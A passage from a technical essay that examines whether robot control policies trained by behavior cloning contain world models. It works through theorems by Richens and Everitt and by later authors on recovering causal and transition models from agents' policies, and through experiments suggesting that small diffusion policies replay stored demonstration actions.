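The theorem also uses "learned" in a weak sense. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy, taken as a function of both its observations and the shift, is informationally equivalent to the causal model. The model is therefore recoverable, in the sense used for robots above. As with the printed list of pushes, a list of thresholds for the monitor would be enough to meet that standard.

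There is reason to expect that an agent that met the condition would have learned more than a list of answers, though the proof does not establish this. In an environment of 20 binary variables, an intervention can leave each variable alone or force it to either value, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations, not counting mixtures of interventions. If no variable has more than three direct causes, the causal network needs at most 160 probabilities. A neural network with limited capacity could hardly store a separate answer for each combination, so it would have to compute the answers from something more compact. For a robot, the strength of this argument depends on how many of those combinations it can handle.

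### Whether the model includes the robot's actions

A robot's push violates the first assumption because it moves the cup, and the cup's position determines whether the robot has succeeded. Richens and Everitt say their theorems do not cover Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of sequential control, when actions influence the utility through the state of the environment. They expect the results to extend to such cases because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Richens and colleagues later proved a separate theorem for agents that pursue many goals in an environment that their actions change.

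As it stands, the 2024 theorem shows that an agent must have a model of how the environment works apart from the agent's own actions. In the sink example, the recovered network relates taps to cups and does not include the monitor's report. The report affects only the score, and the analyst must know the scoring rule from the start.

One could fit the push into this framework by including its result in the utility function. Let the hidden variable be whether the table is dry ($k = 2$) or oiled ($k = 3$). If the cup starts at $s$ and the push has length $a$, let the utility be higher the closer $s + ka$ is to the goal. The push then affects the utility directly, with no variable in between, so the first assumption holds. From a robot that pushed optimally under every shift, the analyst could recover how often the table is oiled and what causes it to be oiled. But the analyst has already supplied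 the formula $s + ka$, which predicts where a push will leave the cup, as part of the utility function.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to decisions that affect the environment. One of their motivating examples is an industrial robot that uses tools and transforms products. Such an extension can require prior knowledge of the decision's effects. In the workshop version of the argument, which contains the example with the cup's probabilities, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the analyst already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and the probability tables for the direct effects.

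In one of the paper's examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler. The system scores well if the grass is wet but loses points for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The analyst must already know the action's direct effect, which is how likely the grass is to be wet with the sprinkler on or off. The analyst then uses this and the system's optimal choices to calculate how likely rain is in each month.

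The extension does add indirect effects. Suppose that a push can move a cup past the edge of a table, and that the cup may then break. The analyst has to supply the probability that each push moves the cup past the edge, but can recover the probability that the cup then breaks. Richens and Everitt's theorems could not recover this second probability, which describes part of what the robot's actions bring about. An earlier version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), likewise recovers the probability tables of all variables except those that the decision directly affects.

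The workshop paper comes closest to a forward model when it considers sequences of decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier action as another environment variable, set by a fixed policy, so that only the later action counts as the agent's decision. The analyst still has to know any effects of the later action within its own time step. But the earlier action's effects on the later state are now part of what is to be recovered, and together with the other tables they give the transition function, which is the kind of model at issue for robots.

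This requires more of the agent, which must now respond optimally to interventions on its own previous action, such as being told that its last push was 30 centimeters, whatever it had intended. It must also do so without seeing the result. If the robot can see where the cup is, its best next push depends only on that position, so its choice reveals nothing about what the last push did. Richens and Everitt's proof deals with the corresponding problem by including hidden inputs among the shifts that the agent must handle. For a robot, this would mean acting well with its cameras covered, knowing only which push it had just made.

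Robots that execute action chunks act without new images for a fraction of a second. An experimenter could fix the first commands of a chunk at an unusual value and let the flow-matching head generate the rest. The later commands might then give some evidence of the cup position the policy has computed. But if no demonstrator ever made a 30-centimeter push, good training performance gives no reason to expect the later commands to suit the result of one.

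The sequential result also assumes that policies are optimal and that the transition function stays the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the near-optimal case as work in progress. To illustrate the second assumption, they give the example of an irrigation system observed on two rainy days, when the soil is already saturated. Someone who analyzed only those days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, which is false in the dry season. The running time of their algorithm also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so extracting a robot's model might be impractical even if the robot met every condition.

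### One fixed policy and many possible changes

The theorems' other demanding premise is that there is a good policy for each shift. To treat these policies as one agent, Richens and Everitt make the shift an input, so the policy becomes $\pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, \sigma)$, where $d$ is the decision, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes and $\sigma$ describes what has changed. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to adjust at once, without experimenting on the new patients.

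A deployed robot policy has fixed weights, so like the doctor it cannot retrain, but nobody tells it that the table has been oiled. Richens and Everitt reply that the missing information makes the task harder, so an uninformed agent needs at least the knowledge an informed one does. If an agent performed well without the description, it could perform equally well when given the description by ignoring it, and the theorem would then apply.

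The reply is correct, but it helps only if such an agent can exist. The monitor at the sink can't see anything, so without a description of the shift it must report "full" with the same probability $r$ in all conditions. Its regret is $r$ when someone has emptied the cup and $1 - r$ when someone has filled it. The larger of these is at least 0.5, the regret it would get by tossing a coin. The monitor therefore can't satisfy a regret bound tight enough to be informative, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned.

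Robots can see many of the changes they must adapt to. If someone moves the cup 5 centimeters, a policy that reaches for wherever the cup appears will still reach it without any information about what moved it. This success is weak evidence for a causal model, because one rule can be right under every distribution when the observations determine which action is best. Richens and Everitt assume domain dependence for this reason.

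Changes that the cameras do not show, such as oil on the table or a heavier cup, are more revealing. As with the slight tilt, a policy might infer them from recent history but not from a single image. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that makes this inference explicitly. It maintains a joint probability distribution over the environment's state and the shift that may have occurred, and uses it to choose actions. A cloned network might learn to approximate this if its demonstrators had adjusted their pushes to suit both dry and oiled tables, but the cloning loss does not require it when all the demonstrations come from one kind of table.

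A VLA could also receive the description in its prompt. If the prompt says that the table has been oiled, the VLA might shorten its pushes by the right amount, perhaps because its backbone learned about oil from text. To meet the theorem's condition, it would have to respond correctly to every such description, including uncertain ones such as "there is a 60% chance that the table has been oiled". An analyst could infer much less from a few correct responses. For example, if the monitor answers correctly when the tap is forced on and when it is forced off, but not for mixtures of the two, the analyst learns only that the cup is usually full in the first case and usually empty in the second. Richens and Everitt likewise expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would yield some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

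Engineers could instead fine-tune the robot for each new kitchen. The theorems allow for this, because they specify only which policy results from each shift, not how it was obtained. But the causal model would then be recoverable from the whole procedure, including the original demonstrations, the new data from each kitchen and the training algorithm, and no single set of weights would have to contain it.

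Cloning may also produce policies that do not adapt at all. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that behavior cloning can rely on features that predict the demonstrator's action in the training data without causing it, and that giving the policy more information can make this worse. If people in the demonstrations always pushed gently when a red cloth lay on the table, because that table was slippery, a cloned policy might push gently wherever it sees red cloth, and it would fail once someone moved the cloth. That failure would not prove that the policy had no information about slippery tables, because a network might encode the relevant facts and still choose its pushes by the color of the cloth. Theorem 3 guarantees only that a good policy can be computed from a causal model.

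## The argument that pursuing many goals requires a model of action effects

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent can pursue enough different goals in one unchanging environment, an analyst can compute an approximate transition function from its policy. This result bears more directly on robots than Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, which concerns a single task under varying conditions. The transition function covers the effects of the agent's own actions, so a good estimate of it is a forward model.

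Under the newer theorem, the agent needs to know less in one respect. Suppose knocking a full cup wets both the saucer and the table within a single time step. An agent can plan for every goal without knowing whether the water reached the table by way of the saucer, since both end up wet either way. It would need to know this only if someone took the saucer away. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new conditions requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals.

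### Goals, failure rates and the error bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent always sees the true state. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other state, which rules out environments where a robot can do something irreversible, such as smashing a cup.

The simplest goals are to reach a given state, or to take a given action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

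The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Its failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1 - \delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

If the best policy achieves some goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

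Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat P$ be the analyst's estimate. Theorem 1 states that the analyst can always find an estimate with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error in the estimated probability is about 0.75 at depth 2, 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. The bound at depth 2 is uninformative, since no estimate of a 50% chance can be wrong by more than 0.5. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound of 0.07 if it can do so for goals up to depth 892. But if the failure rate is 1, meaning that the agent never achieves some goal that another policy could achieve, the bound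 is infinite.

### Finding a probability from a switch

The analyst extracts the transition function by offering the agent bets on the outcomes of its actions. Suppose a cup stands on a mark, and a certain push lands it on a coaster with probability 0.7. The analyst gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can open its gripper, make that push from the mark 10 times and land the cup on the coaster at most 6 times, or it can close its gripper, make the same 10 pushes and land the cup on the coaster more than 6 times.

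The opening action only commits the agent to one alternative. The agent then has unlimited time between pushes to return the cup to the mark, which is always possible because the environment has no dead ends. The agent cannot influence how many of the 10 pushes succeed, so if it can carry out the routine at all, its success depends on which alternative it chose at the start.

The analyst repeats the question with different values of $k$ in place of 6. The number of landings in 10 tries follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

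| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ landings | Chance of more than $k$ landings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches its bet between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, so the smallest $k$ at which it bets on "at most" is $k^* = 7$. The published algorithm then returns $(k^* - \tfrac12)/10 = 0.65$. The proof of the general bound uses $k^*/10$, which gives 0.7, the true probability in this example. Ten tries cannot give a more precise estimate, because a perfect agent switches at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

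At $k = 7$, an imperfect agent that bet on "more than 7" would succeed with probability 0.38 when 0.62 was available, which is a failure rate of 0.38. Any agent with a lower failure rate must therefore switch at the same $k$ as the perfect agent. If the permitted failure rate is 0.5, $k^*$ can be 6, 7 or 8, and the algorithm's estimate can be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

The analyst needs to see only the opening action, not any pushes, but the questions are elaborate. Each try adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so a goal with 10 tries has depth 21. Written out in full, it lists all 1,024 possible orders of hits and misses. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to test. At 10 questions per transition, that would take 20,000 questions, although a smarter search over $k$ would need fewer.

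Rare events are hard to detect this way. Suppose a push tips the cup over one time in a hundred, and the robot can stand it up again. In 10 tries the cup will probably never tip, so a perfect agent bets on "at most 0", just as it would if the push never tipped the cup. Its bet first changes at 69 tries, which requires a goal of depth 139. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons need not learn low-probability transitions. For a kitchen robot, these include many of the accidents a forward model would be most useful for avoiding.

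### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount of training. The analyst's program then gave them a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

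At every amount of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked, with an average error in the recovered probabilities of 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of training and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600. Most of the improvement came from the training. For the agents with 500 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only to 0.155.

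The remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own knowledge, which deeper questions could not correct. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries typically differs from that by about 0.03, which is close to the remaining error.

These agents were model-based, however. Each one estimated the transition function from its training data and used that estimate to choose its bets. The analyst's program received only the bets. The experiment shows that the procedure can find a model in an agent that has one, even if the agent fails at some goals. It is not evidence that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

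### Why one-step goals reveal so little

Theorem 2 concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in the next step. Suppose such an agent can push the cup gently or hard, and it pushes hard whenever the goal is to have the cup on the coaster next. Its choice shows that the hard push is at least as likely to succeed as the gentle one, but both pushes might always succeed, or neither might ever succeed. The proof relies on cases like these, in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, and the probability of a given transition can be anything from 0 to 1. An analyst who sees only the policy therefore cannot rule out any value for any single transition probability.

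The analyst could infer the dynamics from the proportional controller's single well-judged push only because they already had a formula for the effects of pushing. That formula rules out an environment in which all pushes have the same effect, and it makes one push informative about all the others. Theorem 1 assumes no formula, so the analyst needs something else to compare the probability with. Repetition provides this because the chance of more than 6 landings in 10 tries is a known function of $P$, which means each bet compares $P$ with a known number. In the 2024 theorem, random mixtures of interventions provide the comparison instead.

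A lottery with known odds would also work as a standard of comparison, even for goals one step away. If an agent prefers the push to a lottery that pays off 65% of the time, but prefers a lottery that pays off 75% of the time to the push, it has put the probability of a landing at between 65% and 75%. One-step goals don't provide such a standard on their own, but longer goals let the analyst build one from the environment.

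### Simpler bets, random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that much simpler bets are enough. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as three landings in a row or one miss. With $P = 0.7$, the probability of three landings in a row is 0.34 and that of a miss is 0.30, so a perfect agent bets on the landings. The probability of four landings in a row is 0.24, so the agent then bets on the miss. The first bet implies $P^3 \ge 1 - P$, so $P$ is at least 0.68. The second implies $P^4 \le 1 - P$, so $P$ is at most about 0.72. These two questions narrow the range more than the ten questions about 10 tries did, and neither needs a goal deeper than 9. For longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, as long as the failure rate is below one half.

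The same limit applies to Cifuentes's theorem about agents that choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal of the original kind has a failure rate of at most one half, and its bets carry no information. An agent with a failure rate below one half must favor the better bet whenever the difference is large enough, and the analyst can find where its preference changes.

A third theorem allows the agent to see only part of the environment, or none of it. Even an agent that cannot tell one state from another can show what its actions do, because there is no time limit. It can act at random, and sooner or later the cup will be back on the mark and the push will happen again. The agent needs information only for the opening bet, and it must already have that from somewhere. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve the goal without ever being able to tell that it has.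 The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It also might not hold for goals about what the agent observes, since an agent to which every state looks the same could satisfy those without any information about the environment.

Nayebi takes up goals about observations. A test in this setting consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as pushing for one second and then seeing the cup on the coaster. The agent bets on the result through a separate output that has no effect on the world. Bets at even odds are not enough, because an agent should make the same bet whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore adds lotteries with $K$ evenly spaced chances of winning. If the agent's average regret is $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

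$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that bound to 0.15. The analyst recovers the probabilities of observations given the history and a specified sequence of actions, which amounts to a forward model of what the cameras will show.

For fully visible environments, Nayebi also proves a version of Theorem 1 that requires only low average regret over the either-or goals, so the agent can fail completely at some of them. The guarantee is looser and applies to the average transition. With 100 tries and an average regret of 2%, the main terms of the bound come to about 0.18.

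A low average error can also hide a lack of knowledge. In an environment with 1,000 states, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state is 0.001 on average. An agent that always bets on "at most $k$" is right about nearly all transitions, and its average regret is only about 0.1%. The analyst would estimate every probability as zero, with an average error of 0.1%. The theorem would be true of this agent even though it had learned nothing about what its actions do. This is a new form of the constant response that undermined the good regulator theorem. Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments exclude it by requiring that the tests include enough clear-cut bets on each side.

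A recovered transition function does not answer every question about consequences either. It may show that a hard push tips the cup over 70% of the time and a gentle one 20% of the time. But if a hard push has tipped the cup over, the function does not show whether a gentle push would have left it standing on that occasion. Nayebi proves that the answer cannot always be recovered, even from an agent with no regret on these goals.

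### How much a single goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, write that the goals in Theorem 1 form a class that "feels unnatural". They ask how much an analyst can learn from a policy that is optimal for one ordinary reward. Their environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, where $n$ now counts states and not subgoals. The agent sees the state and always takes the same action in it, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. The reward depends on the state and differs between at least two states. The analyst starts out treating all transition functions as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal. This provides exactly

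$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment.

The proof swaps the effects of actions. Suppose policy A is optimal in some environment. If we exchange the effects of A's and B's actions wherever the two policies differ, B does in the altered environment what A did in the original, so B is optimal there. This works for every pair of policies, and ties are rare enough to ignore, so each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to $1/m^n$ of the original set.

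The result holds for rewards summed over a fixed period, discounted over time or averaged over the long run. It even holds for a single step, provided the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with Theorem 2 because the information consists of comparisons between actions. If the agent can push gently or hard, each state contributes one bit, indicating which push is better there but not how well either works. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on environments in which all actions do the same thing, and these make up a vanishingly small share of the environments the analyst considers possible.

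With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, listing all 100 transitions in an environment of this size would take about 432 bits. A policy that is optimal for one reward therefore provides much less information than a complete forward model. The analyst learns more if the policy is also optimal for a second reward and a third. Theorem 1 describes a set of goals rich enough to determine the whole transition function.

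The figure of $n \log_2 m$ bits is also the length of the policy itself, written as a list with one action for each state. Every bit of the list is informative about the environment, because any other list would have been optimal in different environments. But a stored table of the best actions contains the same information, so the calculation does not count against the lookup view. It also applies only to exactly optimal policies. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies, policies with memory and stochastic policies to future work.

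### Whether a cloned policy meets the conditions

When introducing their theorem, Richens and colleagues cite π0 and RT-2 among the model-free agents that generalize across many tasks. It is far from clear that the theorem applies to such policies. A VLA accepts any text as an instruction, so an analyst could type in the goal about 10 pushes, and the policy would output an action chunk. But the instructions in its training data are tasks such as "open the fridge door". Unless the demonstrators also faced bets about how often a push would succeed, and bet well, the cloning loss does not train the policy to choose the right first action.

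Ordinary instructions can contain alternatives too. A person might ask a robot to bring in the cups either on a tray or one at a time. If the robot always chose the safer way, the analyst could learn something from its choice about the risks of carrying a tray. But the analyst would not know the odds of either alternative, so each choice would show only which one was safer, as one-step goals do. To work out the odds, the analyst would have to vary the alternatives in small, known steps, and the robot would have to respond correctly to each variation.

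Theorem 1 also assumes a bound on the policy's failure rate, which behavior cloning may not provide. The cloning loss measures only how closely the policy agrees with the demonstrators. Close agreement gives a low failure rate only on tasks that they recorded and performed almost perfectly, and guarantees nothing about goals that nobody demonstrated. If the policy fails completely at even one of the questions about a transition, the theorem no longer limits the error for that transition.

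Nayebi's lotteries would not solve the problem, because a robot policy outputs movements and has no separate way to place bets. A VLA whose backbone can still produce text could place bets in words, but the analyst would then be testing the text output, which might have no connection to the commands that move the arm.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the conditions are stricter than they need to be. In the experiment, the procedure recovered accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, and Nayebi has since proved that low average regret can be enough. Richens and colleagues also think that many other sets of tasks would work as well as theirs. Robot policies now follow more varied instructions, over longer tasks that a robot can complete in several ways. To do this well, a policy must keep making choices that are good only if they fit the effects of the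 robot's actions. On this view, instruction-following policies are gradually getting closer to meeting the conditions, and the models recoverable from them should become more accurate as they do.

This is a reasonable expectation for agents that learn from the results of their own choices, but it is less convincing for cloned policies. The agents in the experiment made mistakes because they had seen too little data, and their estimates were scattered around the truth. A cloned policy can be wrong in a consistent direction because it copies its demonstrators. If every demonstrator carried the cups one at a time, the policy will probably do so too, even in a kitchen where the tray would be safer. An analyst who treated this choice as a well-informed bet would conclude that trays are dangerous. At best, the analyst would learn what the demonstrators believed about trays.

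More varied instructions also do not provide the questions the procedure needs. A policy that can fold towels, load dishwashers and open doors faces many kinds of decisions but few closely related ones about the same transition. And the reply assumes that the policy's behavior depends on its instructions, which experimenters can check by swapping one instruction for another.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

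Even if a policy met every condition, the proof would establish only the "existence of a world model" in the policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they decline to make claims about what the agent knows.

A cloned policy could in principle meet the conditions, since the theorem does not depend on how the agent was trained. Suppose a demonstrator knows every transition probability in the environment with 20 states and answers all 20,000 questions correctly. One network trained on these answers might store each one separately. Another might learn that a single threshold determines all 10 answers about a transition, and store 2,000 thresholds. The analyst's procedure would return the same transition function for both networks, because it uses only their answers.

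The second network would have a forward model in a much stronger sense. Its thresholds are the transition probabilities, rounded to about the nearest tenth. A probe could probably read them from its activations, they would vary correctly with the action, and altering one would change the network's bet. But the network might use the thresholds only for betting. It could have learned the movements that return the cup to the mark just by copying the demonstrator.

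Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations across all goals taken together. For a single goal, the activations only have to determine the agent's choice on one bet, such as whether the cup will land more than 6 times. The estimate of 0.65 emerges only from comparing the answers to several such questions, which the analyst does in the extraction procedure. The theorem therefore does not imply that a probe could find the probability in the network's activations for a single goal.

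Unlike a probe, the procedure needs no training, so there is no risk that it learned the model itself rather than finding it in the agent. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant for agents that act almost optimally according to their own model of the environment. This variant recovers the agent's model, including any mistakes. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that a cloned policy has one.

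Failing the conditions also would not show that a policy lacks a forward model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate model might still perform badly because it plans poorly, and that probes might find a model that their own procedure misses. A cloned policy that responds to every either-or goal with a meaningless movement could still represent where a push will send the cup.

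## The case that cloned policies recall stored actions

The theorems about general agents infer what a policy must contain from its good performance, whereas the argument for lookup is based on how the policy is trained. A policy can get a perfect score on the cloning loss by returning the recorded action in every recorded scene, and a network with enough parameters can do this by memorizing the recordings. At least one small robot policy appears to do little more than recall recorded actions. The evidence is more mixed for harder tasks and larger models.

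### The exact solution to the flow-matching loss

In symbols, the training described earlier blends a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $z$ into $x = ta + (1-t)z$, where $t$ is the flow time. Given $x$, $t$ and the observation $o$, the head outputs a velocity $b$, and its target is the direction from the noise to the chunk, $a - z$. The loss is the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b(x, t, o) - (a - z)\rVert^2.$$

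Different pairs of chunk and noise can produce the same blend, and the head cannot tell which pair did. Its best output is therefore the average of the possible targets, weighted by how likely each one is. If the chunk was $a$, the noise must have been $(x - ta)/(1-t)$, and the target works out to $(a - x)/(1-t)$. Suppose the recordings contain the chunks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for this observation, each equally often. The exact minimizer is then

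$$b^*(x, t, o) = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - x}{1 - t}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - t a_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right),$$

with weights that add up to 1. The velocity points from the current blend to a weighted average of stored chunks.

For example, suppose two demonstrators faced the same scene, and one pushed a cup one unit left ($-1$) while the other pushed it one unit right ($+1$). At $t = 0.5$ the head receives $x = 0.2$. The noise in this blend was $-0.6$ if the action was $+1$, and $1.4$ if the action was $-1$. Normally distributed noise is about 2.2 times as likely to be near $-0.6$ as near $1.4$, so the weights on $+1$ and $-1$ are 0.69 and 0.31. The weighted average of the two actions is $0.69 - 0.31 = 0.38$, and the velocity is $(0.38 - 0.2)/0.5 = 0.36$.

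Starting from a noise value of 0.5, the exact solution moves the number in five equal steps to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and 1. The number first drifts toward the midpoint, because heavy noise makes the two actions almost equally likely, and then moves to one of them. A start at $-0.5$ ends at $-1$. A regression policy trained on the same pair would output the average, 0, and leave the cup where it was.

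The last step always produces exactly the weighted average of the stored chunks, and this finished chunk is usually almost identical to one of them. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the same property in diffusion models, where the exact solution to the training loss can only replicate training examples.

Like any cloning loss, this one does not include the next observation. Shuffling the pairs of observations and action chunks and discarding the record of which image followed which would not change the exact solution.

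Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each recorded observation has a single chunk, and the exact solution leads from any starting noise to that chunk. Pan and colleagues looked for cases where a trained flow policy would sample both of two alternatives, such as when a robot could pass a T-shaped block equally well on either side. The policy's sampled actions all went to one side. They think this happens because demonstrations are sparse, so two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearby observations.

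The loss has no term for scenes outside the recordings, so a trained network's output there depends on how it generalizes. The network might return the chunk from the most similar recorded scene, mix chunks from several scenes, or compute a reach toward wherever the cup appears. All three behaviors can have the same training loss, so only experiments can test the lookup view, which is a claim about what networks do between training scenes.

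### Thirty demonstrations of grasping a cup

Engineers typically train a diffusion policy with more than 100 million parameters on 50 to 200 demonstrations, and they continue after its error on held-out data has begun to rise. In most of machine learning, a model trained this way does badly on new inputs, but these policies work well on robots. To explain this, He and colleagues propose the lookup view, in which the policy recalls the actions stored for the most similar training image, with similarity measured by the network's internal features.

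Researchers trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The positions covered the workspace evenly except for an empty square in the middle. One camera was fixed and another was mounted on the robot's wrist. After confirming that the policy could reproduce the demonstrations, they placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

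To measure recall, they compared each path the policy produced, $\hat\tau$, with the closest recorded path, $\tau_1$, and the second closest, $\tau_2$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\hat\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}.$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between matching points. A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means a path halfway between two recordings. If the two nearest recordings are 4 centimeters apart and the new path runs 2 millimeters from one of them, the score is 0.95.

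He and colleagues report that the policy almost exactly reproduced a recorded path in every case. When the cup was between training positions, the robot followed the path for one of the four surrounding positions instead of interpolating. With the animal pictures, it still produced a path from the training set. In unfamiliar scenes, it tended to reproduce the same one or two recordings. The score measures only recall, and He and colleagues do not claim that the recalled action was the right one.

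They then built an explicit lookup table, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns the camera images, and in one version also the gripper's position and orientation, into a short list of numbers. Training makes the encodings of two altered copies of the same frame similar and those of different frames dissimilar. When the robot runs, ALT encodes the current view, finds the most similar stored encoding, and returns the recorded actions from that point on. If no stored encoding is similar enough, it flags the scene as unfamiliar.

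On the training positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both grasped the cup every time. ALT produced an action sequence in about 0.009 seconds, compared with about 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used less than 1% as much memory. A cruder lookup table that compared raw pixels also matched every observation to the correct demonstration, but it completed only 63% of the grasps on the robot. A lookup policy's performance therefore depends on how it measures similarity, and ALT uses a trained network to do this.

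The similarity scores are better evidence that policies recall stored actions than ALT's success is. ALT shows that a lookup table is enough for this task, but a policy that worked differently could have done equally well. The result with the cat and dog pictures is also less striking than it sounds, because the pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view and the wrist camera presumably still showed the real scene.

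The task required little more than replaying stored actions. It involved one object and one demonstration per position, and a gripper can often grasp a cup by following a path recorded for a slightly different position. Feedback also helps a lookup policy, because after each chunk it receives new images and may recall the next chunk from a different demonstration. It can therefore combine chunks in an order that nobody recorded.

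He and colleagues limit their conclusion to small datasets. In a toy experiment, they trained networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its 20 training points and almost nothing between them, but drew the whole star when trained on 100,000. On an ellipse, networks trained on few points did fill in gaps where the points lay close together. He and colleagues accept that policies trained on much larger datasets may begin to generalize over actions, although in 2025 they thought this was beyond the state of the art. They also don't know whether ALT would still perform as well as a diffusion policy with more data.

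### A task that defeats a simple table

Pan and colleagues tested a table on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires very precise positioning and careful contact. Their table found the five recorded states closest to the current one and averaged the corresponding chunks, giving more weight to closer states. Its success rate depended on the length of the chunk:

| Steps in each chunk | Success rate of the table |
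|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Regression policies averaged 58% on this task and flow policies 78%. Pan and colleagues conclude that lookup cannot explain success on such tasks, but say it might explain success on simpler ones, such as picking up a can.

The result rules out one kind of table, but a table with a better measure of similarity could still work. In the cup experiment, changing that measure raised the success rate from 63% to 100%. But the lookup view explains much less as the table needs a more elaborate encoder to pick the right entry. If the encoder must compute exactly how a tool sits relative to its hook before retrieving an action, most of the skill is in the encoder rather than the list of actions.

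Pan and colleagues compared policies on 28 benchmarks and found that regression does about as well as flow on most tasks. To explain the exceptions, they separated three ingredients of a flow policy: it learns a whole distribution of actions, it receives noise during training, and it refines its output over several rounds, each with its own training target. They call the third ingredient supervised iterative computation.

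They then built a policy with only two rounds. The first round predicts the action from the observation alone. For the second, training supplies a blend of nine tenths recorded action and one tenth noise, and the network predicts the action again:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi(o, 0, 0) - a\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(o,\; 0.9a + 0.1z,\; 0.9) - a\rVert^2\Big].$$

When the policy runs, the second round receives nine tenths of the first round's answer, with no noise. This policy does not learn the distribution of actions. On Tool-Hang, with one network architecture throughout, the average success rates were:

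| Policy | Noise in training | Supervised iteration | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | no | no | 0.46 |
| Noise only, one round | yes | no | 0.54 |
| Iteration only, two rounds | no | yes | 0.33 |
| Two-round policy | yes | yes | 0.74 |
| Flow, nine rounds | yes | yes | 0.66 |

Noise alone helped a little and iteration alone hurt performance, but the combination matched or outperformed flow. Pan and colleagues suggest that the noise trains the network to correct imperfect drafts. Without it, the second round trains on drafts that vary too little and fails on those it receives in use.

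The extra round's training target is the recorded action, so it learns to move a draft action closer to what a demonstrator did. Like a flow head, it does not evaluate the action's likely results.

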